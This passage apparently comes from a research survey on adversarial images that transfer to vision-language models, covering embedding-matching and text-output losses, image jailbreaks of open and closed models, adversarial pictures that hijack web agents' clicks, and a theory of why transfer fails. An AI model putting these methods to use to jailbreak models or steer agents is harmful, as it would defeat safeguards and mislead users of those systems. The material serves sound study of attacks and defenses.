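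The main results use the best weight for each of these four victims, which an attacker without access to the victim couldn't know. An equal mix would have done at most 0.017 worse on any of them, so it's a reasonable default when the victim is unknown.

Raising the perturbation budget from 8 to 32 increased Chain of Attack's CLIP score by at most 0.008 on each of the five victim models, so perturbation size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to its transfer. PRAFAttack gained a great deal from a larger budget, although Shahgir and colleagues measured this under different conditions.

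### Class names with competing classes

A text target works much better when the loss compares it with other text. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loss in UnivIntruder, an attack that fools image classifiers with a single CLIP surrogate. Its task is also harder than that of the attacks on individual photographs, because one universal perturbation must push many different images towards the same class.

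UnivIntruder needs the names of the victim's classes and a public collection of labelled images, but not the victim's training data. For a public image x with label y and a target class t, it compares two differences:

D_image = f(x′) − f(x)
D_text = g(t) − g(y)

D_image is the change in the image's embedding caused by the perturbation, and the text difference is the change in the text embedding from the original label to the target. The attack calculates a similar text difference for every other class the victim can predict. It then applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between D_image and each text difference, and minimises the cross-entropy loss for the target. If the target is "hen", raising its similarity isn't enough if the similarity for "partridge" rises just as much.

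Xu and colleagues use differences between embeddings to remove biases in the public images. If all the images have a slight blue tint, for example, the tint affects both f(x′) and f(x) and largely cancels in the difference. The modality gap should cancel too. In the three-number example, changing a cat picture into a car picture and changing the caption "cat" into "car" both give the difference (0, −0.8, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 1. Moving the cat picture across the gap gives (−1.2, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the text difference.

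UnivIntruder also applies random rotations, shifts, rescaling, flips and blank patches to the image at each step. Xu and colleagues removed each component in turn. The table gives targeted success rates on ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 32.

| Version | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 77.6% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 66.8% | 45.1% | 70.7% | 48.7% |
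| No competing classes | 20.4% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| No random transformations | 2.4% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

The version without competing classes is closest to Zhao and colleagues' text target, since it only raises the similarity to one piece of text. It still uses differences, which should cancel the modality gap, yet it loses 50 to 60 points, so the gap can't be the only problem with a plain text target. A classifier picks the highest of its 1,000 scores, and a perturbation that makes an image more like a hen can also make it more like other birds. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the attack still succeeds 65% to 84% of the time without the competing classes.

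Comparing classes isn't enough either. Xu and colleagues ran three earlier targeted attacks using CLIP as an ordinary classifier, which scores each class name relative to the others. These attacks had average success rates of 9.4%, 11.2% and 28.2%, compared with 69.7% for UnivIntruder. The methods differ in several ways, but the ablation suggests that the random transformations explain much of the gap.

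Zhao and colleagues optimised both targets without these important transformations, which also limits what their 2023 comparison can show. They suspected that the text target was weaker because of overfitting. If so, the image target's lead might shrink if both attacks used transformations.

Xu and colleagues also tested perturbations aimed at "hen" on closed vision-language models, with 100 photographs and a budget of 16.

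| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Target and original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target described as an artificial layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Original object only | 16% | 20% | 18% |

They count the first two rows as successes, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. If only the target counts, the rate for GPT-4o falls to 16%. Even so, a text target can transfer to closed vision-language models. The task was easier than Zhao and colleagues' because the answer had to include only a single common object instead of the scene from a full caption. The budget was also twice as large.

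### Text as an addition to a middle-layer loss

Text can also improve an attack that gets most of its signal from images. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, train a network to produce untargeted perturbations. Its main loss pushes the activations at a middle layer of VGG-16 away from those of the original. A second loss uses CLIP to pull the altered image's embedding towards the text of a wrong class and push it away from the text of the correct one:

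‖f(x′) − g(wrong)‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖f(x′) − g(correct)‖)²

For a wrong class, they draw 16 random class names and take the one least similar to the original image.

The modality gap may keep the second term at zero. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2s), where s is the cosine similarity. The term is above zero only when the distance is below 1, which requires a similarity above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.313 for matching pictures, which gives a distance of 1.17. Unless the text prompts raise the similarity above 0.5, the loss only pulls the image towards the wrong class.

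Adding the CLIP loss to the middle-layer loss still strengthened the attack. The middle-layer loss alone reduced the average accuracy of classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft from about 91% to 51.1%. Adding the CLIP loss with prompts made of "a photo of a" and the class name lowered it to 46.7%, and replacing the prompts' opening words with vectors learned from labelled images lowered it to 43.9%. The corresponding accuracies for ImageNet classifiers were 42.9%, 40.4% and 38.6%. The perturbation budget was 10 in all cases.

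The wording of hand-written prompts made little difference. Replacing "photo" with "sketch" changed average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 46.7% to 47.0%. Learning the prompt was more useful, and 16 learned vectors worked better than 4.

These results don't show that text is a better target than a picture, because the CLIP loss also adds a second surrogate, a vision transformer, to an attack that otherwise uses only a convolutional network. The added surrogate could help with either kind of target. Yang and colleagues didn't test a version that pulls the CLIP embedding towards pictures of the wrong class.

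### Which pictures, and how many

Zhao and colleagues found that real COCO photographs and pictures generated from their captions performed comparably as targets, so the source of the target picture seems to matter little. They used generated pictures because an attacker may want a scene for which no photograph is available.

The number of pictures can matter more, at least when the target is a class. Xu and colleagues replaced the class names in UnivIntruder with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 example pictures per class and tested the resulting attacks on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, class names performed as well as or better than 16 pictures per class, even though the pictures came from the victim's own training data, which should have given them an advantage.

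A photograph of a hen also specifies a background, a pose and a camera angle, so an attack that matches its embedding is optimized to reproduce these too. Using the class name "hen" as the target avoids this problem because the word leaves those details open. Inkawhich and colleagues had a similar problem at middle layers and suggested targeting the average of many pictures. The details of a single picture are less of a drawback when the target is a full scene, as with the COCO captions in the 2023 study, because many of them belong to the target.

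A person's name works badly as a text target when CLIP hasn't learned what that person looks like. Xu and colleagues tested this on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 celebrities, with a face-recognition model as the victim. One reference picture per person outperformed the names, and four per person raised the success rate above 90%. Later attacks on closed models also use several reference pictures, but combine them with matching at middle layers.

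## Losses on the generated text, 2023–2024

An embedding-matching loss is computed on the vision encoder's output. An attacker who can run a whole open VLM can also compute a loss on the text the model generates. This output loss directly measures what the attacker wants to control, and optimizing it almost always works on the surrogate. In the studies of 2023 and 2024, however, these images transferred poorly to other VLMs unless the victim was closely related to the surrogate.

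### From the target text back to the pixels

Let x be the image, p the user's prompt and y₁ to y_T the tokens of the target text. The attacker minimises

L(x) = −Σ log P(y_t | x, p, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Each term is the log-probability of one target token, given the image, the prompt and the target tokens before it. During the attack, the surrogate receives the whole target text at once and generates nothing, and the attacker reads off the surrogate's probability for each token.

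The gradient then travels back through the language model to the visual tokens H, through the connector to the encoder's features Z, and through the encoder to the pixels. In the first version of LLaVA, where H = W · Z, the step through the connector is

∇_Z L = Wᵀ · ∇_H L

Suppose there are only two features and the gradient at the visual tokens is (1, 2). A connector with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns this into (4, 6) at the encoder's features, while one with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1) turns it into (1, 0). The two attacks would change the picture differently even if the encoder and the language model were the same. An embedding-matching loss on that encoder would give the same gradient in both cases because it doesn't depend on the connector.

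The loss also depends on the prompt. An image optimised with "Describe this image" is fitted only to that prompt, so an attacker who wants the same effect for many prompts has to sum the loss over them.

This loss is poorly suited to untargeted attacks, because when the probability of "a dog on a beach" is lowered, the model can still output "a brown dog by the sea", which is also correct. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore raised the probability of a chosen wrong sentence, even though any wrong description would have met their goal.

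### Two losses tested on Bard

Dong and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between a text loss and an embedding loss on a closed system. They tested Google's chatbot Bard between 10 and 15 September 2023, shortly after it began to accept images. Their untargeted embedding attack maximised the squared distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images, summed over three encoders.

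Both attacks used the same 100 photographs, a budget of 16 and the same optimiser, which was designed for attacking several surrogates at once. An attack succeeded only if Bard got the main object wrong, and mistakes about colour, number or background didn't count.

| | Embedding attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2 | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 |
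| Wrong main object | 22% | 10% |
| Bard rejected the image | 5% | 1% |

Bard described the main object correctly in all the unaltered photographs it accepted, and rejected 1% of them.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack did better because vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do. Commercial systems like Bard usually have much larger language models than the open surrogates do. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two attacks differ in more than where the loss is applied.

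*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 as the encoder for both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and either that encoder or a CLIP ViT-L/14 for BLIP-2, depending on the version. The three language-generating surrogates in the text attack therefore had at most two different encoders between them, while the embedding attack used three different encoders.

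The embedding attack succeeded more often on Bard when it used more encoders. In a smaller test on 20 images, it succeeded on at most one image (5%) with a single encoder, 10% to 15% with two, and 20% with all three. The text attack's 10% is within the range for one or two encoders, so the choice of surrogates could explain some or all of the gap in the main test. The rates from the smaller test are very rough, though, because it used only 20 images.

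The main result is also imprecise. Treating the two sets of 100 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 points for the 12-point difference. The text attack also had a harder task, because it had to steer the surrogates to one chosen sentence, while the embedding attack could move the image in whichever direction was easiest. The score did not measure whether the text attack reached that sentence.

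Dong and colleagues then tried the embedding images on three other closed systems. The images succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4V, 26% on Bing Chat and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Bing Chat rejected another 30% because it detected noise in them. The test did not include the text-attack images, so it adds nothing to the comparison of the losses. The rates apply to the versions available in autumn 2023.

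The embedding-loss images that fooled Bard also fooled it when the user reworded the request for a description, as one would expect from an attack that changes the image's features without using a prompt.

Later attacks on closed models still used encoders as surrogates. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* made its images on three versions of CLIP and used the optimiser from the Bard study as one of its baselines. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) optimised on pairs of image and text encoders and did not query the victim while doing so.

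### A large test on open models

Schaeffer and colleagues applied the text loss to a harder task: finding image jailbreaks, which are images that lead a VLM to comply with harmful requests. One image had to work for many different requests, including ones not used in the optimisation. They summed the loss defined above over a set of requests paired with compliant answers and over all the surrogates under attack.

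Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and evaluated more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models built with the same code, in which two models can differ in a single component or training choice. They also trained 18 more models of this kind with newer language models. They could use these models to study which shared features, if any, make an image transfer between models.

Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, produced the main score by rating each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful for the harmful purpose). Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, not that 87.5% of the answers were harmful. They also measured the text loss on requests held back from the optimisation. They dropped two automatic classifiers of harmful text because they often disagreed with the classifiers' judgements.

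Images optimised on a single VLM always succeeded on that VLM, usually within 500 steps. Safety training of the language model made no difference to how long this took. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the surrogate's vision encoder or language model. The result was the same whether the images began as random noise or as a photograph.

Attacking an ensemble didn't improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image against each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image succeeded on all eight surrogates but failed on every model outside the group, even after much longer optimisation. Fooling eight models took about as many steps as fooling one and reached the same loss. For classifiers, by contrast, Liu and colleagues had improved targeted transfer by attacking several networks at once.

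The failures with a shared encoder help locate the problem. The training methods compared in the study adjust the connector and the language model but leave the encoder unchanged. If two VLMs share an encoder and process the picture in the same way, they therefore compute the same features for the adversarial image, and any difference in their answers must arise in the connector or the language model.

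### Transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They took models with the same encoder, language model and random starting weights in the connector, and varied one aspect of the training. The table below gives approximate scores on the victims. In each of the first two comparisons, the surrogate scored about 87.5% under attack.

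| How the victim's training differed | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | 30% | 40% |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | No transfer |

The victim remained partly vulnerable after training on additional data, but additional passes through the same data gradually removed the effect. Versions saved after 1.25 or 1.5 passes behaved most like the surrogate, and by three passes the attack raised the score by only about 10 points.

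The two-stage model is the most informative case. Its first stage trains only the connector while the language model stays fixed, and its second stage trains both. The one-stage surrogate trains both from the start. The extra stage in effect gives the connector different starting weights for the joint training. Earlier work on Prismatic had found that the two methods produce equally good models, yet the image didn't transfer from the surrogate to the two-stage model at all. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way visual features enter the language model is critical for transfer.

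Attacking several near-identical models at once worked much better. One of nine such models served as the victim, and the image was optimised on one, two or all eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved as surrogates were added, and with all eight the score came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, with no transfer even from eight surrogates.

This success has limited relevance to a closed model, since an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it. It matters more for a system built by lightly retraining an open model, because the original and other retrained versions may be public. But Schaeffer and colleagues do not precisely define "highly similar", and the two-stage model shows that sharing an encoder, language model and starting point may not be enough.

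### Reasons for the failure

One possible reason, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Their 512 × 512 images had three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 values in total, each with 256 possible levels. That allows roughly 10 to the power of two million images, whereas a text attack that chooses 20 tokens has only about 10 to the power of 100 options. The optimiser can therefore find an image that works on eight surrogates without finding anything that other models share.

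The count can't explain the whole difference, because attacks on classifiers and encoders search similarly large spaces and do transfer. Even with a pixel budget of 16, each value still has up to 33 levels, which leaves about 10 to the power of 1.2 million images of the same size. The difference probably depends on how much of that freedom the loss leaves outside the features that models share. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), which offers a theory of these failures, reports that text attacks transfer among Prismatic models for which image attacks had failed.

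The optimisation may also have been too weak. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a long but simple optimisation and list no random image transformations. They say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that another method might have given very different results. For classifiers, results from a plain output loss don't reliably show what a better-regularised attack can achieve. UnivIntruder, for example, depended on random transformations for nearly all of its targeted success.

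Schaeffer and colleagues show that optimising a standard text loss until it succeeds on every surrogate doesn't produce transferable image jailbreaks, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

### Comparing text losses with embedding losses

These failures and the success of embedding attacks on closed models come from studies that differ too much for the comparison to show that the text is the wrong place for the loss.

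| | Embedding attack on Bard | Text attack on Bard | Text attack on Prismatic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong main object | One wrong description | Compliance with many harmful requests |
| Pixel budget | 16 | 16 | None stated |
| Score | Share of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers | Average rating of harmfulness |
| Victims | Closed | Closed | Open |

The attacks differ most in their goals. To make a VLM misdescribe a picture, an attacker only has to change the features that the encoder passes to the language model. If the features of a panda picture resemble those of a cat, a language model that works normally will describe a cat. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to requests that may have nothing to do with the picture. An embedding-matching loss can use a picture of a cat as its target, but it has no equally direct target for compliance.

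Schaeffer and colleagues let the optimiser change the pixels more freely than Dong and colleagues did, which should have made their task easier, so the failure to transfer was not caused by perturbations that were too small. The extra freedom may even have made overfitting worse, although the study didn't test this.

Embedding attacks weren't uniformly successful in 2023 either. When Zhao and colleagues used an image as the target, their attack had hardly any effect on LLaVA. It had to produce a particular description, while any wrong object counted as a success in the Bard study. The weak result on LLaVA suggests that the gap between the Bard and Prismatic studies comes partly from how specific their goals were.

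Some evidence suggests that images optimised with text losses also fail to transfer when the goal isn't an unsafe answer. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two VLMs for other purposes in 2023 and couldn't get them to transfer either. CroPA, a 2024 attack, was designed to find one image that produces the same output for many prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues list it as successful across prompts but not across models. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which reproduced and extended the attack, reports cross-model results only for untargeted attacks. One reason it gives is that VLMs take in visual information in different ways, which makes it hard to trace how a change in the image will affect the output tokens.

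A clean comparison would use the same VLMs as surrogates for both losses, so that the encoders were identical. It would also keep the pictures, target descriptions, budget, number of steps and random transformations the same, and score the answers against the target. The Bard study kept the pictures, budget and optimiser the same, but not the surrogates or the goal.

### Claims of successful transfer

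Some studies do report that images optimised with text losses transfer to other models. Niu and colleagues (2024) optimised image jailbreaks on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and claimed that they worked on four other open VLMs, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this claim in detail and found several problems with the evidence.

Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success if it didn't begin with a phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", so even nonsense counted. They also gave no rates for unaltered images, so readers couldn't tell how often the victim models would have complied anyway. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompt from one published example without any image, it produced a nearly identical answer. The reported success rate of about 25% on LLaVA was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models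 without an attack.

The differences between conditions were often about 5 points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of about 10 points from random sampling alone. They had an interest in the outcome, since the claim contradicted their own results. The missing baseline is still a serious gap, and the LLaVA example shows that it can matter.

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues add image transformations and regularisation, and replace the exact target text with a target based on its meaning. They claim strong transfer, but their scoring and baselines need the same checks.

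The clearest later evidence comes from a different task, operating a web browser, which Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. The VLM agent receives a screenshot and a list of the items on the page, then names the item to click. The researchers altered one picture on the page, such as a product photograph, to make the agent choose that product. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the click, and they tested only cases in which the agent chose something else when the page was unaltered.

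Han and colleagues' loss covers only the tokens that determine the click. An agent's full answer often includes an explanation that the browser software discards, and a loss on the full answer mostly rewards reproducing that explanation. On the models under attack, narrowing the loss shortened the target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average and raised success from 70.4% to 91.9%. Optimisation on the full answer failed to converge within the time limit. Han and colleagues don't report whether the shorter target also improved transfer.

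They did test transfer between VLMs. The table shows the average loss for the intended command on the victim in some of their tests. A lower loss means the victim gives the command a higher probability.

| Surrogate | Victim | Success | Loss with the attack | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% | 0.115 | 93.4% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% | 0.206 | 90.9% |
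| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% | 0.184 | 65.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% | 0.392 | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% | 0.531 | 46.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% | 0.880 | 31.6% |

The first three victims are newer versions or close variants of the surrogate. Success ranged from 81.2% to 93.5% across all such pairs and from 4.5% to 23.8% between different model families.

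The loss fell on every victim, even where the attack almost always failed. The perturbation therefore transfers to unrelated models to some extent, but usually not enough to change the choice. For example, if an attack raises the probability of the intended item from 0.1 to 0.3 while another item falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the loss on the intended item drops by about half, but an agent that picks the most probable item still clicks on the other one. This may be why OpenFlamingo's loss fell by slightly more than ShareGPT4V's in relative terms, while its success rate was less than a third as high. In this table, the loss after the attack is a better guide to success than how much the loss fell.

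These results agree with those of Schaeffer and colleagues on unrelated models but show more successful attacks on related ones. Sharing an encoder made no difference in the Prismatic experiments, whereas Han and colleagues attribute their success within families to features that the related models share. The task may explain much of this difference, because choosing one item on a page is a narrower change than complying with many harmful requests. Han and colleagues also varied the page layout and the neighbouring items during optimisation, which should reduce overfitting in much the same way as random transformations.

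Adversarial images made with an output loss on a model that generates no text can also transfer to closed VLMs. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), six commercial VLMs captioned adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 classifier. The basic attack with momentum succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, ranging from 19.0% on Gemini to 42.7% on one of two Claude models. The strongest combination of methods reached 84.3% on Grok.

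These attacks are untargeted, and a language model scored how wrong the captions were, so the rates aren't comparable with those for attacks that aim for a chosen answer or a jailbreak. But they are evidence against the idea that output losses in general are unsuited to attacking VLMs. The classifier's loss doesn't pass through a connector or a language model, which are the obstacle according to Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with shared encoders.

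## Why some attacks fail to transfer: a 2025 explanation

Gupta and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks can transfer when they target data that every model receives in the same form, such as the pixels given to a classifier or the text given to a chatbot. Attacks on a model's internal activations transfer only if the two models' activations are geometrically aligned, which roughly means that the same activation values have the same meaning in both. They count an image attack on a VLM as an attack on activations, because the language model receives the image only after a connector has turned it into vectors specific to that VLM.

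### Two networks that compute the same function

The proof starts with a network whose score is a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, f(x) = w · φ(x). Here φ(x) is the list of H activations for input x, and w holds the output weights. Take any invertible matrix Q and build a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw. Its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

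The two networks therefore give the same score for every input, even though their activations differ. Any change to the input harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d to the activations instead of changing the input. The first network's score changes by w · d and the second's by (Qᵀw) · d = w · Qd, which is generally a different number. The table gives an example with two activations, where Q is a quarter turn.

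| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the original input | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Output weights | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Original score | 4 | 4 |
| Activations after a change to the input | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Score after that change | −1 | −1 |
| Activations after adding (−2, −1) directly | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Score after adding it | −1 | 4 |

In network A, the input change and the direct edit each shift the activations by (−2, −1) and lower the score by 5. In network B, the same input change shifts the activations by (−1, 2) and also lowers the score by 5, but the direct edit has no effect.

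To find out how much of an edit usually carries over, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation. An attacker who can add a vector of limited length does best to point it along w. The fraction of the effect that reaches the second network is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine similarity between w and a randomly rotated copy of itself. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so R is usually tiny. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1/H, and its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πH)).

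With H = 1,024, the average size is about 0.025, so an edit that moves the first network's score by 10 moves the second's by only about 0.25 on average, and half the time in the wrong direction. The paper's bound limits the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, to 1.2%. For at least a fifth of the effect, the limit is about 3 in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues concede that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. The proof also covers only a layer that feeds directly into a weighted sum. If each activation passes through a nonlinear function next, most rotations would change what the network computes, but reordering the activations wouldn't. Nothing makes two separately trained networks put the activation that responds to wheels in the same position.

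### Editing activations and computing a loss on them

Attacks such as ILA and FIA use feature-level losses but change only pixels, so in the terms of the proof they are input attacks. If an attacker found pixels that shifted network A's activations by (−2, −1), the same pixels would lower network B's score by 5 as well. This result is therefore not evidence against feature-level losses.

If two networks differ only by a rotation of their activations, an attacker can compute a feature-matching loss on either one and get the same result. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the distance or cosine similarity between two images' activations is the same in both networks, and so is its gradient at the pixels. The proof is therefore no reason to prefer an output loss to a feature-level or embedding-matching loss. Real surrogates and victims compute different functions, and a pixel attack has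 to overcome this difference.

Some attacks do edit activations while they search for the image. ILPD, for example, shrinks the change at a middle layer of the surrogate. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) perturb the surrogate's features directly, several times, before searching for pixels that reproduce the result. They argue that earlier feature-level attacks amount to a single step in feature space, along the direction of feature importance, however many steps they take in pixel space. In their tests, P2FA transferred better than the earlier attacks. The victim still receives only an image, so the proof doesn't predict that P2FA will fail.

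### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the claim on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They looked for universal perturbations, which must each work on many images. Pixel perturbations were about as successful on the other classifiers as on the source classifier used to make them, or slightly less so. Perturbations added directly to a hidden layer's activations could be just as successful on the source classifier, but they were ineffective on the others. This held for every hidden layer they attacked.

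Their next test used soft prompts on language models. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that the attacker places in front of the user's request. These vectors have the same form as the model's word vectors but don't have to match any real word, so a soft prompt also edits internal representations. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models whose vectors had the same length. Across eight models in three size groups, the soft prompts almost never worked on a model other than the source. The optimisation was often unstable even on the source, which Gupta and colleagues say limits what they can conclude.

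Closely related models gave the opposite result. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved a version every 200 steps, which produced 13 models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with the same success rate as on the source model.

The researchers compared the models' representations with two measures. Average cosine similarity compares the two models' vectors for the same input, number by number, so rotating one model's vectors changes the score. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. A CKA of 1 means the two arrangements are the same except for rotation and scale.

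| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Separately developed models | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost none |

Some separately developed pairs have a CKA as high as the fine-tuned pairs, but their vectors for the same input are nearly perpendicular. Networks A and B in the example are an extreme case: their CKA is 1, but the best edit doesn't transfer at all. For edits to activations to transfer, the coordinates have to match as well as the arrangement. Comparing these pairs with the fine-tuned ones can't isolate the effect of the coordinates, though, because the fine-tuned models also share nearly all their weights.

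Shared input data doesn't guarantee transfer either. Angell et al. (2026) found in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* that text jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than jailbreaks written in a cipher. They suggest that natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

### Why an image might count as an activation change

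Every language model receives text as the same words, but it receives an image only as the visual tokens its particular connector produces. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat an adversarial image as a change in the representation the language model receives.

They tested one half of this contrast with text jailbreaks on Prismatic VLMs. They optimised a string on two surrogate models at a time, added it to harmful requests, and tried it on 14 others. The same string could succeed every time on one victim and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger when the victim had the same kind of language model as the surrogates, while a shared vision component made little or no difference. The VLMs received no image in this test, so the results mainly concern transfer between language models.

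For the other half, they gave several VLMs the same 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and compared the models' representations at the encoder's output, after the connector and in the language model's last layer. After the connector, no two VLMs had similar representations. By the last layer, the representations were highly similar again among VLMs with the same language model.

A language model can apparently extract the same content from quite different visual tokens. So two VLMs can agree about ordinary pictures even when an adversarial perturbation works only with the tokens of one of them. This would also explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between two VLMs that differed only in an extra stage of connector training.

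The CKA scores are less clear because they were high after the connector for some groups of models. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector. Without that step, a large component common to all the pictures can raise the score even if the models arrange the pictures differently.

Gupta and colleagues also bypassed the connector by optimising noise on its output vectors, so that the loss depended only on the language model. This noise did transfer to other VLMs. They conclude that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of the connector.

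The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it. An attacker who can only submit a picture can't insert vectors after the victim's connector, and there may be no picture that produces the necessary vectors in several VLMs at once. The noise, which is itself an activation edit, also transferred at the point where the pictures' vectors were dissimilar. A possible reason is that related language models still process their input vectors in the same way, even when their connectors turn the same picture into different vectors.

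In the 2025 paper, Gupta and colleagues describe alignment as one sufficient condition for such attacks to transfer, and allow that there may be others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the ICLR 2026 version, calls alignment the key mechanism and reports that aligning the representations restores transfer for image jailbreaks. It also argues that image perturbations fail to transfer because they produce perpendicular vectors in different models, but perpendicular vectors alone don't prevent transfer. In the example, the input change shifts the activations by (−2, −1) in one network and (−1, 2) in the other. These shifts are perpendicular, yet they lower the score equally.

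The connector can't explain every failure, either. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that jailbreak images also fail to transfer between Chameleon models, which process image and text tokens together from the start and have no LLaVA-style connector. Gupta and colleagues infer that these models also represent images differently, but they didn't study models of this type.

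### Images that transfer despite different connectors

Embedding-matching images transfer between VLMs with unrelated connectors, which they should not do if they behaved like activation edits. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports an average success rate of 77.1% on ten closed VLMs, using three CLIP models as surrogates.

Untargeted attacks can also succeed across different connectors. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that connectors' internal representations often differ substantially because both the encoder and the language model shape them. They trained a stand-in connector on CLIP's image and text embeddings, without access to any victim model, and attacked it together with the encoder. The resulting images lowered the victims' caption quality by an average of 58% and their accuracy on questions about pictures by 32%.

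Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial images transfer, including those of Zhao and colleagues. They note that these attacks may change the image's meaning, elicit toxic text in general, or aim for something narrower than compliance with every harmful request. They don't know which of these differences matters most.

The narrower target plausibly explains why embedding matching transfers. Embedding matching imitates a target picture, which a jailbreak image doesn't have. If the victim's encoder produces features like those of the target picture, the victim's connector converts them into roughly the tokens it would produce for that picture, so it doesn't matter that another VLM would use different tokens.

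### How much alignment the encoders need

For an embedding-matching attack, the alignment that matters is therefore between the surrogate's encoder and the victim's. The proof suggests a way to express how much they need. Let u(x) be the surrogate's embedding of an image and v(x) the victim's, and suppose that

v(x) = Q · u(x) + e(x)

Here Q is a fixed rotation and e(x) is whatever the rotation fails to explain. For an adversarial image x′ and a target picture t,

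‖v(x′) − v(t)‖ ≤ ‖u(x′) − u(t)‖ + ‖e(x′) − e(t)‖

Q drops out because a rotation doesn't change distances. If the attack brings the image within 0.3 of the target on the surrogate, and the unexplained part adds at most 0.2, the image is within 0.5 of the target on the victim. The encoders need to place the same images close together, but they don't need to use the same coordinates. This condition is much weaker than the one for soft prompts.

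However, the encoders must also agree on the adversarial image x′, which they may not do even if they agree perfectly on ordinary photographs. The attack minimises only the first term on the right, and it can do so by exploiting features peculiar to the surrogate, which makes the second term large.

CKA ignores rotations, so it suits this weaker condition better than it suits activation edits. *One Attack to Fool Them All* uses it to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, on 1,000 COCO photographs. Some pairs of earlier layers, for example between CLIP-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, were more similar than the final layers. But the photographs were unaltered, so the scores don't measure e(x′). Outsiders also can't run the comparison on a closed model's encoder.

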